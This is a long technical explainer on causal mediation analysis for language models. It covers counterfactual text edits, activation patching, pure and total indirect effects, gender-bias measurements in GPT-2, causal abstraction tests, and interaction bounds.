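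Within the network, all three differences from the original are total effects. One could choose a hidden state and divide either the 0.3 or the 1.3 into a part that passes through that state and a part that goes around it. A comparison between a copied state and a text edit therefore has to use a state from the same edited text. A state copied from the pronoun edit could carry the whole 0.3 and still seem to explain little if it were compared with the 1.3.

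The relevant number depends on the question. If an employer asks whether the software treats two equally qualified people differently because one is a woman, 0.3 is closer to the answer, although the employer might want to change the name along with the pronoun. If the question is how differently men and women would fare under the software, including all the effects of gender on their careers, the answer is 1.3.

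The pronoun edit requires less knowledge than an edit that also changes the job, because the editor can leave Emily's job as written. To make James a paramedic, the editor has to rely on a view about how gender affects careers, which isn't in the text.

### How researchers obtain the edited text

For the CEBaB dataset, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them as if one aspect of the visit had been different and everything else the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. Including the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls from four stars to two.

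This design holds the other three aspects fixed, so it measures a direct effect. In CEBaB's causal graph, this is also the total effect, because no aspect influences another. Suppose we think that a noisy room makes service worse because waiters mishear orders, and we add an arrow from noise to service. The same pairs of reviews now give only the direct effect of noise, even though the texts and the model's outputs haven't changed.

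An editor who changes as little as possible may preserve things that the concept would have changed. For example, if a review ends with "we'll be back next week", and the edit makes the food terrible but leaves the ending, it has held the diner's overall verdict fixed. Toker and colleagues go further and argue that tests based on human edits assess how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it recovers causal effects. I think this is too strong, because the difference in output between a review and its edited version is a real effect on the model, and exact for that pair. But it is uncertain which consequences of the concept the editor allowed to change.

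In 2023, Gat and colleagues used language models to edit the text. Their prompts list the other concepts to hold fixed, which they derive from a causal graph. They hold confounders fixed, and add mediators only when measuring the direct effect.

They show the difference with a patient's message about a severe cough, a sore throat and a changed sense of taste. In their graph, a cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms. GPT-4 left the sentences about the throat unchanged. To measure the total effect, they told GPT-4 to keep only the changed sense of taste, and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. In one answer the throat was still sore, "though not severely so", and in another it was only slightly sore.

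Either could be a correct counterfactual for some patient. To get the average right, GPT-4 would have to mention sore throats as often as they accompany mild coughs, and Gat and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. They suggest reweighting the generated texts by the correct probability, which requires knowing that probability.

The wording of a prompt is a better guide than its name to what an edit measures. Toker and colleagues compare several prompts for editing CVs, and they describe one, "Fix All", as holding every other concept fixed. But in the prompt they print, they tell the model that some of those concepts may need adjusting for consistency. They ask the model to keep all other aspects unchanged in a different prompt, "Only Change". A reader going by the names would probably think "Fix All" measures a direct effect and be less sure what "Only Change" measures.

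Matching uses existing texts instead of writing new ones. To estimate what happens when the service in the lobster review becomes good, one looks for a real review with good service and the same opinions on everything else. Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as a match. It fits those opinions but mentions pizza instead of lobster, and its style and length may differ as well. For a single text, this violates premise 2. Over many texts, the accidental differences can cancel if they are unrelated to the concept being changed. If people who praise the service also tend to write longer reviews, averaging won't remove the effect of length. Gat and colleagues found matching up to 1,000 times faster than generating texts with a language model.

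Gender-swapped biographies are the clearest example of a direct-effect edit. Lemberger and Saillenfest cite De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), who used approximate counterfactuals to measure how gender information affects classifiers that guess a person's occupation. Swapping gendered words, such as "she" for "he", leaves in place the other details that correlate with gender, such as a research topic or a previous job. A classifier's predictions could stay the same after the swap and still differ greatly between men and women because of those details.

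### Generating both texts from a causal model

LIBERTy, the dataset collection by Toker and colleagues, starts from the causal model instead of the text. For each of three tasks (predicting violence against nurses, detecting diseases and screening CVs), they write equations for how each concept depends on others and on random noise. They then draw values for all the concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text of about 300 to 350 words from these values, a template and some details about a made-up person.

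Pearl's three-step procedure produces the counterfactual. Abduction fixes the noise, the template and the personal details at their original values. Action sets the chosen concept to its new value. Prediction recomputes the equations, so any concept downstream of the chosen one can change. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the result.

One of their examples is an interview with a nurse named James. The equation for his department is

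department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise),

with results below 0 or above 3 set to those limits. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and James's race has the code 0. Departments run from 0 for family practice through 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry to 3 for emergency. If the noise for James is 0.8, his value is 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. Changing gender to female while keeping the noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1. In the published counterfactual, the nurse is a woman who works in intensive care. With noise of 1.3 the values would be 2.2 and 1.7, and the nurse would have stayed in psychiatry.

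Toker and colleagues use the equation to make the counterfactual definite, not as a serious theory of nursing careers. Because the department responds to gender, the difference in a model's output is a total effect in both the network and the larger graph. However, the larger graph treats personal details as noise, so James's hobby of learning Spanish stays the same for the female nurse. In a graph where gender influences hobbies, the same difference would again be a partly direct effect.

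GPT-4o's output also has to be deterministic. If its words were drawn at random, nearly identical prompts could produce entirely different stories. Toker and colleagues always take the most probable word, so each set of inputs gives one text. The average in the definition of ICaCE then covers a single text, and the estimate is exact.

The paired texts differ in ways that the equations don't account for. Both nurses have the same type of licence in their lists of concepts, but James says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the female nurse says she trained as a practical nurse from the start. In another pair, the only concept changed is a marketing applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but only the second CV says that she has led teams and increased client engagement. If a screening model prefers the second CV, the team leadership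 may be the reason.

Under Toker and colleagues' definition, these differences are effects of the concept. GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text, and the concept was the only input to that process that changed, so it caused every difference in the text. Premise 2 then holds automatically, but "the effect of socioeconomic status" now includes GPT-4o's habits of phrasing. Random differences of this kind should cancel over many pairs. If GPT-4o regularly gives better-off applicants more impressive achievements, those differences won't cancel, and the average will describe a world where GPT-4o writes the CVs. Human readers found the pairs fairly convincing as versions of one person's text, rating them 4.44 out of 5 on average, and 4.07 for CVs.

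The same definition affects how to interpret LIBERTy's results about bias. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's class probabilities when a concept changes. For gender in CVs, the sum is 0.208 for GPT-4o and 0.432 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the generated data. The effect built into the data is 0.369. They suggest that training to reduce bias may explain GPT-4o's low figure. But in the CV equations, gender changes education, which in turn changes work experience, volunteering and certificates. A model that ignored every mention of gender and used only the qualifications could still have a sum well above zero. Measuring how much of the 0.208 is a response to gender itself would require a second set of CVs with the qualifications held fixed.

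### Direct and indirect effects from text alone

With such a second set, text edits would separate direct from indirect effects without access to the model's hidden states. This works for Emily's biography because one can write "she" next to any name, job or hobby, so all four combinations are possible texts. Running the model on each gives every effect exactly.

It doesn't work for the questions that Han and colleagues study, because one of the four combinations, the old meaning in the new wording, can't be written. Write Y(d, s) for the output on a question with meaning d and wording s, and let d' and s' be the meaning and wording after an edit. The direct effect they want is

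Y(d', s') − Y(d, s'),

which changes the meaning while keeping the wording at its edited value. In the terms used here, it is a total direct effect (TDE). Their approximation uses a third wording s'' that does preserve the meaning:

Y(d', s') − Y(d, s'').

The error in this approximation is Y(d, s') − Y(d, s''), the difference that the two wordings would make if both could express the original meaning. Nobody can measure this error without the missing question, so the best one can do is make s'' resemble s'.

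For arithmetic, the two edits blank out different words in "What is 50 times 20?" For questions without an obvious key word, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes rephrased versions. One question asks what people practise by reading a newspaper, and the answer is literacy. The version with a new meaning begins "Using newspapers to wrap gifts" and has the answer "money", while the version that keeps the old meaning begins "Using newspapers to read articles". Claude then answers the rephrased questions to check that the meaning changed or stayed the same as intended.

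Han and colleagues start with questions that a model answered correctly, so its accuracy before the edits is 100%. In their tests of 2024 models, accuracy fell slightly when they changed only the wording and much more when they also changed the meaning. This is evidence that the models' answers depended on meaning, but weaker evidence that the models understood the new questions. For example, "What is [blank] times 20?" has no answer, but because the measure counts changed outputs, almost any reply other than the original answer, 1,000, counts as a response to meaning.

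In general, no text edit changes only a chosen hidden state, even approximately. Changing the text changes whatever the model computes from it, both in that state and along the paths that bypass it, and we usually can't find a second text that changes one but not the other. Changing only the state requires intervening inside the model.

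## What copying a hidden state measures

An interchange intervention copies the mediator's value from the edited run, M(x'), into a run on the original text and recomputes all later layers. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the output of this mixed run minus the ordinary output y(x). Every state that the mediator can't influence has the same value as in the original run, so the edited text can affect the output only through M.

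The mirror run is a run on the edited text with M(x) copied in. Its output minus y(x) is the pure direct effect (PDE), and y(x') minus its output is the total indirect effect (TIE).

The researcher runs one ordinary pass on each text, however many mediators are tested, and one mixed pass in each direction for each mediator. Testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes per pair of texts.

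Both runs must have a matching position for the copied state. "Nurse" and "man" are one token each, so the second position in one sentence corresponds to the second position in the other. Changing "nurse" to "male nurse" would move every later word one place to the right, and we would have to decide which states in the two texts correspond. Vig and colleagues used only professions that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token.

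### Neurons, heads, layers and subspaces

The size of an indirect effect depends on the mediator, so "the indirect effect of gender" is incomplete unless the researcher says which hidden state they copied.

The smallest commonly used mediator is a neuron, which is a single number. Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that a layer passes on, whereas many other papers use it to mean an internal value of the feed-forward block. In either case, nearly the whole network lies on paths that bypass the neuron.

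For an attention head, we can copy either the vector it adds to the residual stream or only its attention weights. Vig and colleagues copy the weights. This changes how much the head takes from each position, but the vectors at those positions still come from the original text. A head may attend to the same words in both runs but take different information from them, a difference that copying its output would include and copying its weights would miss.

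"Copying a layer" can mean copying only what the layer adds to the residual stream, which leaves the earlier layers' contributions unchanged. It can also mean copying the whole residual vector after the layer, which also copies the earlier layers' contributions at that position. A researcher can do either at one position or at all of them.

A subspace is a set of directions in a vector. Suppose that a residual vector has only two entries, and that it is r = (1, 2) on the original text and r' = (3, 0) on the edited one. Copying the first entry gives (3, 2), a vector that neither text produces. To copy the component along a direction v of length 1, we compute

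r + (v·r' − v·r)v.

The two texts' activations, (1, 2) and (3, 0), have the same component along (1, 1)/√2, namely 3/√2, so copying that component changes nothing. Along (1, −1)/√2, the components are −1/√2 and 3/√2, and copying the second text's component into the first turns (1, 2) into (3, 0). The entire difference between the texts therefore lies along (1, −1)/√2, although both neurons differ between them.

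No single type of mediator is best for every purpose. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, whose journal version appeared in March 2026, compares the advantages and disadvantages of each type. It describes the mediators in current use as mostly linear and recommends looking for new ones that are easier to interpret for the same amount of computation.

A mediator with more neurons does not always have a larger indirect effect. If copying one neuron raises a score by 2 and copying another lowers it by 2, copying both leaves the score unchanged.

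### The same run under different names

Language-model papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for two different effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use it for the TIE because the experiment that measures the TIE is more common in their field. Ban and colleagues also use it for the TIE, while Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and use it for the PIE.

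| Source | Its name | Subtraction | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl; Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect | y(x, M(x')) − y(x) | PIE |
| Ban and colleagues; Vaidyanathan and colleagues | natural indirect effect | y(x') − y(x', M(x)) | TIE |
| Pearl; Vig and colleagues; Ban and colleagues | natural direct effect | y(x', M(x)) − y(x) | PDE |

(Vig and colleagues divide each difference by y(x), and Ban and colleagues subtract logarithms.)

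Many papers avoid these names and speak of noising and denoising. They call one text clean, usually the one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and the other corrupted. Noising runs the clean text with a state from the corrupted one, and the result is the drop in output. Denoising runs the corrupted text with a state from the clean one, and the result is the recovery. Which effect each of them measures depends on which text we treat as the starting point:

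| | Clean text is the edited text x' | Clean text is the original text x |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: clean output minus patched output | TIE | −PIE |
| Denoising: patched output minus corrupted output | PIE | −TIE |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the first column. But someone studying stereotypes might call "The nurse said that" the clean text. Copying the state from "The man said that" into it is then noising, and the result is the negative of the PIE of changing "nurse" to "man". Vaidyanathan and colleagues would call this result the TIE of changing "man" to "nurse". Both descriptions are correct, because reversing the direction of a change turns a PIE into a TIE with the opposite sign.

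### The total effect of a hidden state

"Total effect" is ambiguous too. So far the cause has been a change in the text. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, instead treat a node inside the network as the cause. Their total effect of changing a node Z from z to z', when the model reads a text u, is

Y(u | do(Z = z')) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

An interchange intervention runs the model on a text u but replaces a node's normal value z with z', its value on another text. The resulting change in output is the total effect of changing the node from z to z', because it includes everything that happens downstream of the node. If the other text is an edited version of u, this change is also the pure indirect effect (PIE) of the edit through that node. It excludes any effect of the edit that reaches the output without passing through the node.

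McGrath and colleagues also define direct and indirect effects for individual nodes. To measure the direct effect, they change the node and hold all other nodes at their original values, so the change can reach the output only along the path straight from the node. The indirect effect covers all the other paths from the node to the output.

A small linear model shows how the two sets of terms differ. Let the output be y = m + d + b, where m is the node, b is the bypass, and d = −0.7m is a later state that partly cancels the node. The text edit raises m from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2.

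| Cause | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text edit, with m as mediator | 2.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| The node m, going from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |

The edit's indirect effect equals the node's total effect. Their direct effects are unrelated, because one comes from b and the other from m.

The −0.7 resembles what McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on each of 15 other prompts from the dataset, and recorded the score of the token that the model had originally ranked first, which gave the layer's total effect. To approximate its direct effect, they applied the model's final matrix to the layer's output, with the normalisation before that matrix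 held at its original scale. With the scale fixed, the scores are the sum of the layers' contributions, so each layer's share is well defined.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct contribution suggested. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, because later layers that depended on the removed one might also fail. But when they replaced an important attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. These two changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 10 points directly, its total effect may therefore be only about 3.

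The PIE also includes these reactions, because an interchange intervention lets later layers recompute. A small PIE can mean that the model makes little use of a state, or that later layers compensate for changes in it.

The replacement states in this experiment came from prompts about other people and other facts, so they differed from the originals in far more than one concept. The results therefore measure how much the model depends on a layer for a given prompt. Measuring a concept's effect through that layer would require a state from an edited text where only the concept had changed.

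### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to such edits. They tested five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, on two types of sentence.

The first dataset, Professions, combines 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] was fired because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. The edit replaces a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman". The output measure is the same pronoun ratio used for "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues checked that GPT-2's pronouns followed gender in every template. After "man", "he" was between 3 and 55 times as likely as "she", depending on the template.

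The second type of sentence comes from two human-written collections, Winobias and Winogender, which test whether systems resolve pronouns by stereotype. One Winobias sentence begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, a sensible continuation is "was caring", and if "she" is the farmer, it is "was screaming". The measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". The edit changes "she" to "he", which should raise this ratio if the model assumes nurses are women.

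All the effects are proportional changes from the original ratio:

| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Professions: total effect | Professions: sum of separate neuron effects | Winobias: total effect, selected sentences | Winobias: total effect, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 82 | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| small | 117 | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| medium | 345 | 115.9 | 3.5 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
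| large | 774 | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| xl | 1,558 | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results mostly support this, although the medium and large models have about equal effects. The Professions results show no steady trend with size, and the second-largest model has the smallest effect.

Most of the Winobias results exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences. The selection guarantees a positive average total effect, even for a model that responds to the pronoun at random. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small averaged 0.066 on sentences selected this way, more than half of the distil version's 0.118. With all 160 sentences, the distil version's average drops to 0.012. The three largest models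 keep clearly positive averages without selection, so the trend with size doesn't depend on it.

The total effects for Professions partly reflect ordinary knowledge of English. A model with no stereotype would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but it would still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratios were 1 and 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. A stereotype makes the effect larger by lowering the starting ratio. This also helps explain why the averages are so large, since a few sentences with very low starting ratios can dominate them. In GPT-2 small, the average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions carry stronger stereotypes. Within the dataset, the logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

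Vig and colleagues then looked for which parts of the network carry the effect. On Winobias, they tested the attention weights from the final pronoun to the rest of the sentence as mediators, first one head at a time and then in groups. A small number of heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. To build a group, they started with the best single head and kept adding whichever head raised the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of copying all 144. Most of the remaining heads added little, and many reduced the effect. In an untrained model, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

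The top heads also had recognisable attention patterns. In one example, a head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation. Another head in layer 5 attended to the words just after that occupation, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other occupation.

For the Professions sentences, the mediators were neurons at the position of the profession. In GPT-2 small, swapping about 4% of these neurons had the same effect as swapping all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding and the first layer. The choice of position may explain why the neurons' effects peak in early layers while the attention heads' effects peak in the middle layers. Swapping neurons at "nurse" in a later layer doesn't change the information that heads have already copied to other words.

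The concentration in early layers did not appear with every edit. In a shorter conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The 100 strongest neurons in GPT-2 small were then spread over the embedding and the first nine layers, with only about 30 in the embedding and the first layer. Vig and colleagues add that the model can't tell a singular "they" from a plural one, which makes this edit harder to interpret.

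### Adding up separate effects

In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons add up to 4.0, but copying all of them at once gives 112.3. The neurons include the embedding of the profession, which is the only place where the two inputs differ, so copying them all reproduces the edited run. The result must therefore equal the total effect, whether the neurons work together or separately.

Vig and colleagues take the gap between the sum of the individual effects and the joint effect as evidence that neurons act in synergy. The gap does show synergy on their scale, but much of it may come from the scale itself. Suppose that 100 neurons each multiply the pronoun ratio by 1.0485, regardless of what the others do. Each alone causes a proportional change of 0.0485, and these changes add up to 4.85. Together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 114, a proportional change of 113. On a log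 scale, their effects would add up exactly. The comparison with the published figures is rough because those are averages over many sentences, but the example produces a gap of about the right size without any synergy on the log scale.

Adding up the effects of neurons from different layers can also count the same information several times, because the residual stream carries values from one layer to the next. Consistent with this, Vig and colleagues found that neurons at the same index in the vectors of neighbouring layers often had similar effects.

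For the heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate indirect effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, both for the strongest individual heads and for all heads together. In every model except distil, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so on these sentences the attention weights carried more of the effect than everything else did.

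Since TE = PDE + PIE + INT, the interaction is small when the direct and indirect effects add up to nearly the total. Vig and colleagues tested this by computing both indirect effects, the PIE and the TIE, for every head on every Winobias example. The two would be equal if there were no interaction. A straight line fitted to them had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, with an R-squared of 0.78.

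The slope means that the TIE was, on the whole, about as large as the PIE. The fit leaves 22% of the variation in the TIE unexplained, so the two could differ considerably for a particular head and sentence. For example, one point that Vig and colleagues left off their graph to keep it readable had a PIE of 0.60 and a TIE of 1.07. The approximate equality is therefore better evidence about averages over these sentences than about a single head on a single sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the approximate equality to the edit, which swaps one pronoun and so changes the hidden states very little.

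The direct and indirect effects also add up to the total effect when all the neurons are copied, but only because no direct effect remains.

Two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, gave similar results for attention heads. The results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text, were less consistent. There are several ways to compute the probability of a two-word continuation with these models, and in the larger BERT the concentration in a few heads appeared with one method but not another.

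### The mirror run in practice

Ban and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction. They used 164 pairs of premise and conclusion with verbs like "laughed" and 164 with phrases like "pushed a rock", which may not apply to each person separately. The models almost never changed their answer. They judged that the conclusion followed in every "laughed" pair and in nearly every "pushed" pair. But their odds did change, so Ban and colleagues measured the change in log odds rather than the share of answers that changed.

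One experiment ran each model on a sentence with "pushed a rock" and set chosen neurons to the values they had with "laughed", at every position in the text at once. The total indirect effect (TIE) is how much of the edit's change in log odds this removed. Most neurons had a TIE near zero, and the largest effects were in the middle layers. In RoBERTa-large and one version of DeBERTa, resetting the top 1% of a layer's neurons was enough to remove the edit's full effect.

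One neuron in that version of DeBERTa had an average TIE of 0.67, while the average total effect was 0.86. If this neuron had not responded to the new verb, more than three quarters of the average effect would have disappeared. Copying its "pushed" value into a "laughed" sentence would instead measure the PIE, which Ban and colleagues did not report and which need not be 0.67. Their results and those of Vig and colleagues can't establish whether gender is represented in earlier layers than this distinction between verbs, because the models, the positions of the copied states and the kind of indirect effect all differ.

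### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

Besides measuring the size of an effect, researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a particular hidden state acts as a variable in an algorithm they propose the network might be running. This is the central method of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with the first use of causal abstraction to interpret AI models.

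The idea depends on an algorithm itself being a causal model. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out, we can write any program as variables that determine one another. We can then intervene on a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding intervention on the network, and see whether the results match.

Suppose a model completes "2 + 3 + 4 =" with 9. One hypothesis is that it first adds the left pair, S = 2 + 3, and then adds the last number. To test whether a certain hidden state holds S, we run the model on another sum, "1 + 7 + 6 =", where S is 8 and the answer is 14, and copy the state from that run into the run on the first sum. If the hypothesis is right and the state holds S, the model should now answer 8 + 4 = 12. If the state has no influence, the answer should stay at 9. If the state holds the finished result, the answer should be 14. If the model instead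 adds the right pair first and the state holds 7 + 6 = 13, the answer should be 2 + 13 = 15. We repeat this with many pairs of sums and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the current general form of the theory. Earlier versions covered interventions that replace a step of the computation. This one also covers interventions that transform a step, such as adding a fixed vector to a layer's output. It also includes a graded notion of faithfulness, so an algorithm can describe a network to some degree. This is useful in practice because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes, researchers studying large models can usually hope only for an approximate match.

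Geiger and colleagues describe activation patching, causal mediation analysis, concept erasure and several other methods in this framework, but the methods can still estimate different quantities. For instance, patching and mediation analysis copy a state from another text, whereas concept erasure computes a new one.

Passing the test does not measure a total effect, as the sums show. If the first sum is the original text and the second is the edited text, the total effect on the answer is 14 − 9 = 5. Copying the state moves the answer from 9 to 12, so the PIE is 3. The state passes the test perfectly because 12 is the answer the hypothesis predicts. If the copy had reproduced the total effect, the answer would have been 14 and the hypothesis would have failed.

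The same state can carry none of the effect of a different edit. If we change only the last number, from "2 + 3 + 4 =" to "2 + 3 + 5 =", S is 5 in both texts, so the PIE is 0, while the total effect is 1. The algorithm correctly predicts both effects. The test shows what a state represents and how the model uses it, but how much of an edit's effect passes through the state also depends on the edit.

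Sometimes the variable is the concept itself. A simple algorithm for verb agreement might store whether the subject is singular or plural and then choose the matching verb. If the model uses this algorithm, copying the stored number should have the same result as editing the noun. Researchers often score this test by the model's most likely answer, so a state can pass without carrying the whole effect. Suppose that the plural verb has a probability of 0.05 on the original text, 0.98 on the edited text, and 0.70 when we copy the state. The plural verb is the most likely answer in both of the last two cases, so the state passes, but the total effect is 0.93 and the PIE is 0.65. The other 0.28 requires changes in states outside the mediator, such as a second copy of the number at another position, which the algorithm doesn't include.

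## Interaction between a hidden state and the rest of the model

The direct and indirect effects of an edit do not add up to its total effect when the mediator's influence on the output depends on the bypass. Two small models show how much the sum can differ from the total. In both, the edit changes the mediator m and the bypass b from 0 to 1. In the first, y = m + b − mb, so either change is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. In the second, y = mb, so the output rises only if both change, as with the aspirin patient.

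| Model | y(x) | y(x, M(x')) | y(x', M(x)) | y(x') | PIE | PDE | INT | TIE | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both routes necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, the PIE and the PDE add up to 2 because both include the same one-unit rise. In the second, they add up to 0 because neither change has an effect on its own. The mediator accounts for the whole effect in the first model and none of it in the second when measured by the PIE, and the reverse when measured by the TIE.

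*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two cases as OR and AND circuits. In its made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted text consists of random words. Copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Copying the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already reflects both words. So denoising, which here measures the PIE, finds only the neuron, while noising, which measures the TIE, also finds the head and both embeddings.

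The first model only partly describes backup components, such as the compensating layers that McGrath and colleagues found. If a head raises a score by 1 and a later head makes up 0.7 of that when the first one stops, then y = m + 0.7b(1 − m). This gives PIE = 1 and TIE = 0.3, so noising can still find the first head, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

Reversing an edit swaps the PIE and the TIE and flips their signs, so an AND becomes an OR. For example, if a model needs both m and b to produce a plural verb, removing either one is enough to prevent the plural verb.

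### Paths and recanting witnesses

An indirect effect is a special case of a path-specific effect, which is the effect of a cause along a chosen set of paths. Pearl defines path-specific effects by choosing which inputs to each variable take their new values and which keep their old ones. Suppose X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To find the effect of X along the path X → Z → W → Y, we compute W from the new value of Z and the old value of X, then compute Y from the new value of W and the old value of Z. The calculation therefore uses two values of Z, the new one for W and the old one for Y.

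Pearl left open which of these effects experiments can recover. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found the condition in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005) and illustrated it with the AIDS drug AZT. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want the effect of AZT with the arrow from antibiotics to survival switched off. Each patient must then have the pneumonia he would have on AZT and the antibiotics he would have taken without it. This requires two values of pneumonia for the same patient, the one with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the one without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

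Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. R is a recanting witness if one included path leads from the cause to R, another leads from R to the outcome, and an excluded path also leads from R to the outcome. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers, but headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Switching off the painkillers' effect therefore creates no conflict, and ordinary experiments are enough to measure the remaining effect.

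The proof that experiments fail when there is a witness uses two populations, each made up of three equally common types of people:

| Type | Population A: R untreated, R treated | Population B: R untreated, R treated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people have R = 1, so no experiment can tell the populations apart. Now let V be a copy of R, and let the outcome be 1 if either R or V is 1, and the result of a coin toss otherwise. To isolate the path through V, we compute the outcome from V's treated value and R's untreated value. In population A, at least one of these values is always 1, so everyone has the outcome. In population B, both are 0 for the third type, so only 5/6 of people have it. The same experimental results are therefore compatible with two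 different path-specific effects. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, but *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes these effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

A transformer has a recanting witness for every attention head and every feed-forward block. A layer computes s = r + (sum of the heads' outputs), so the incoming vector r reaches s both through each head and directly. If we copy one head's output from the "man" run into the "nurse" run, s combines an output computed from the "man" version of r with the "nurse" version of r itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasise that this direct path is part of the architecture. r also bypasses each head through the other heads in the same layer. A feed-forward block computes t = s + F(s), so s reaches t both through F and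 directly.

The shape of the graph carries over to a network, but the proof about the two populations doesn't, because in a network we can see both values of r. The mediator and the bypass meet again in s, and anything the model computes from s can combine them. Whether they interact depends on that computation. If it were linear, the interaction would be zero, though r would still be a recanting witness.

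### What limits the size of the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the effect of a single mediator into the parts defined earlier, TE = PIE + PDE + INT and TIE = PIE + INT, and then derive a bound on INT. Let z be the residual stream that the mediator writes to, with value z₀ on the original text. The edit changes the mediator's contribution to z by δ_M and the bypass's contribution by δ_B. If Ψ(z) is the output that the rest of the model computes from z, the four passes are

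Ψ(z₀), Ψ(z₀ + δ_M), Ψ(z₀ + δ_B) and Ψ(z₀ + δ_M + δ_B).

These values of z are the corners of a parallelogram. We can move around inside it by adding a fraction p of the mediator's change and a fraction q of the bypass's change:

g(p, q) = Ψ(z₀ + pδ_M + qδ_B).

The PIE is the change in g as p goes from 0 to 1 with q = 0, and the TIE is the same change with q = 1. INT is the difference between them, so it is the integral over the parallelogram of the rate at which the slope in p changes with q. Writing H for the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, and H̄ for its average over the parallelogram, we get

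INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and therefore |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest ‖H‖ in the parallelogram).

The interaction can be large only if the edit moves the mediator a long way, moves the bypass a long way, or reaches a region where the later computation has a large second derivative. In the earlier toy model, y = m + 2b + 3mb, both changes have length 1 and the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which is 3. The formula gives INT = 3, which equals the bound.

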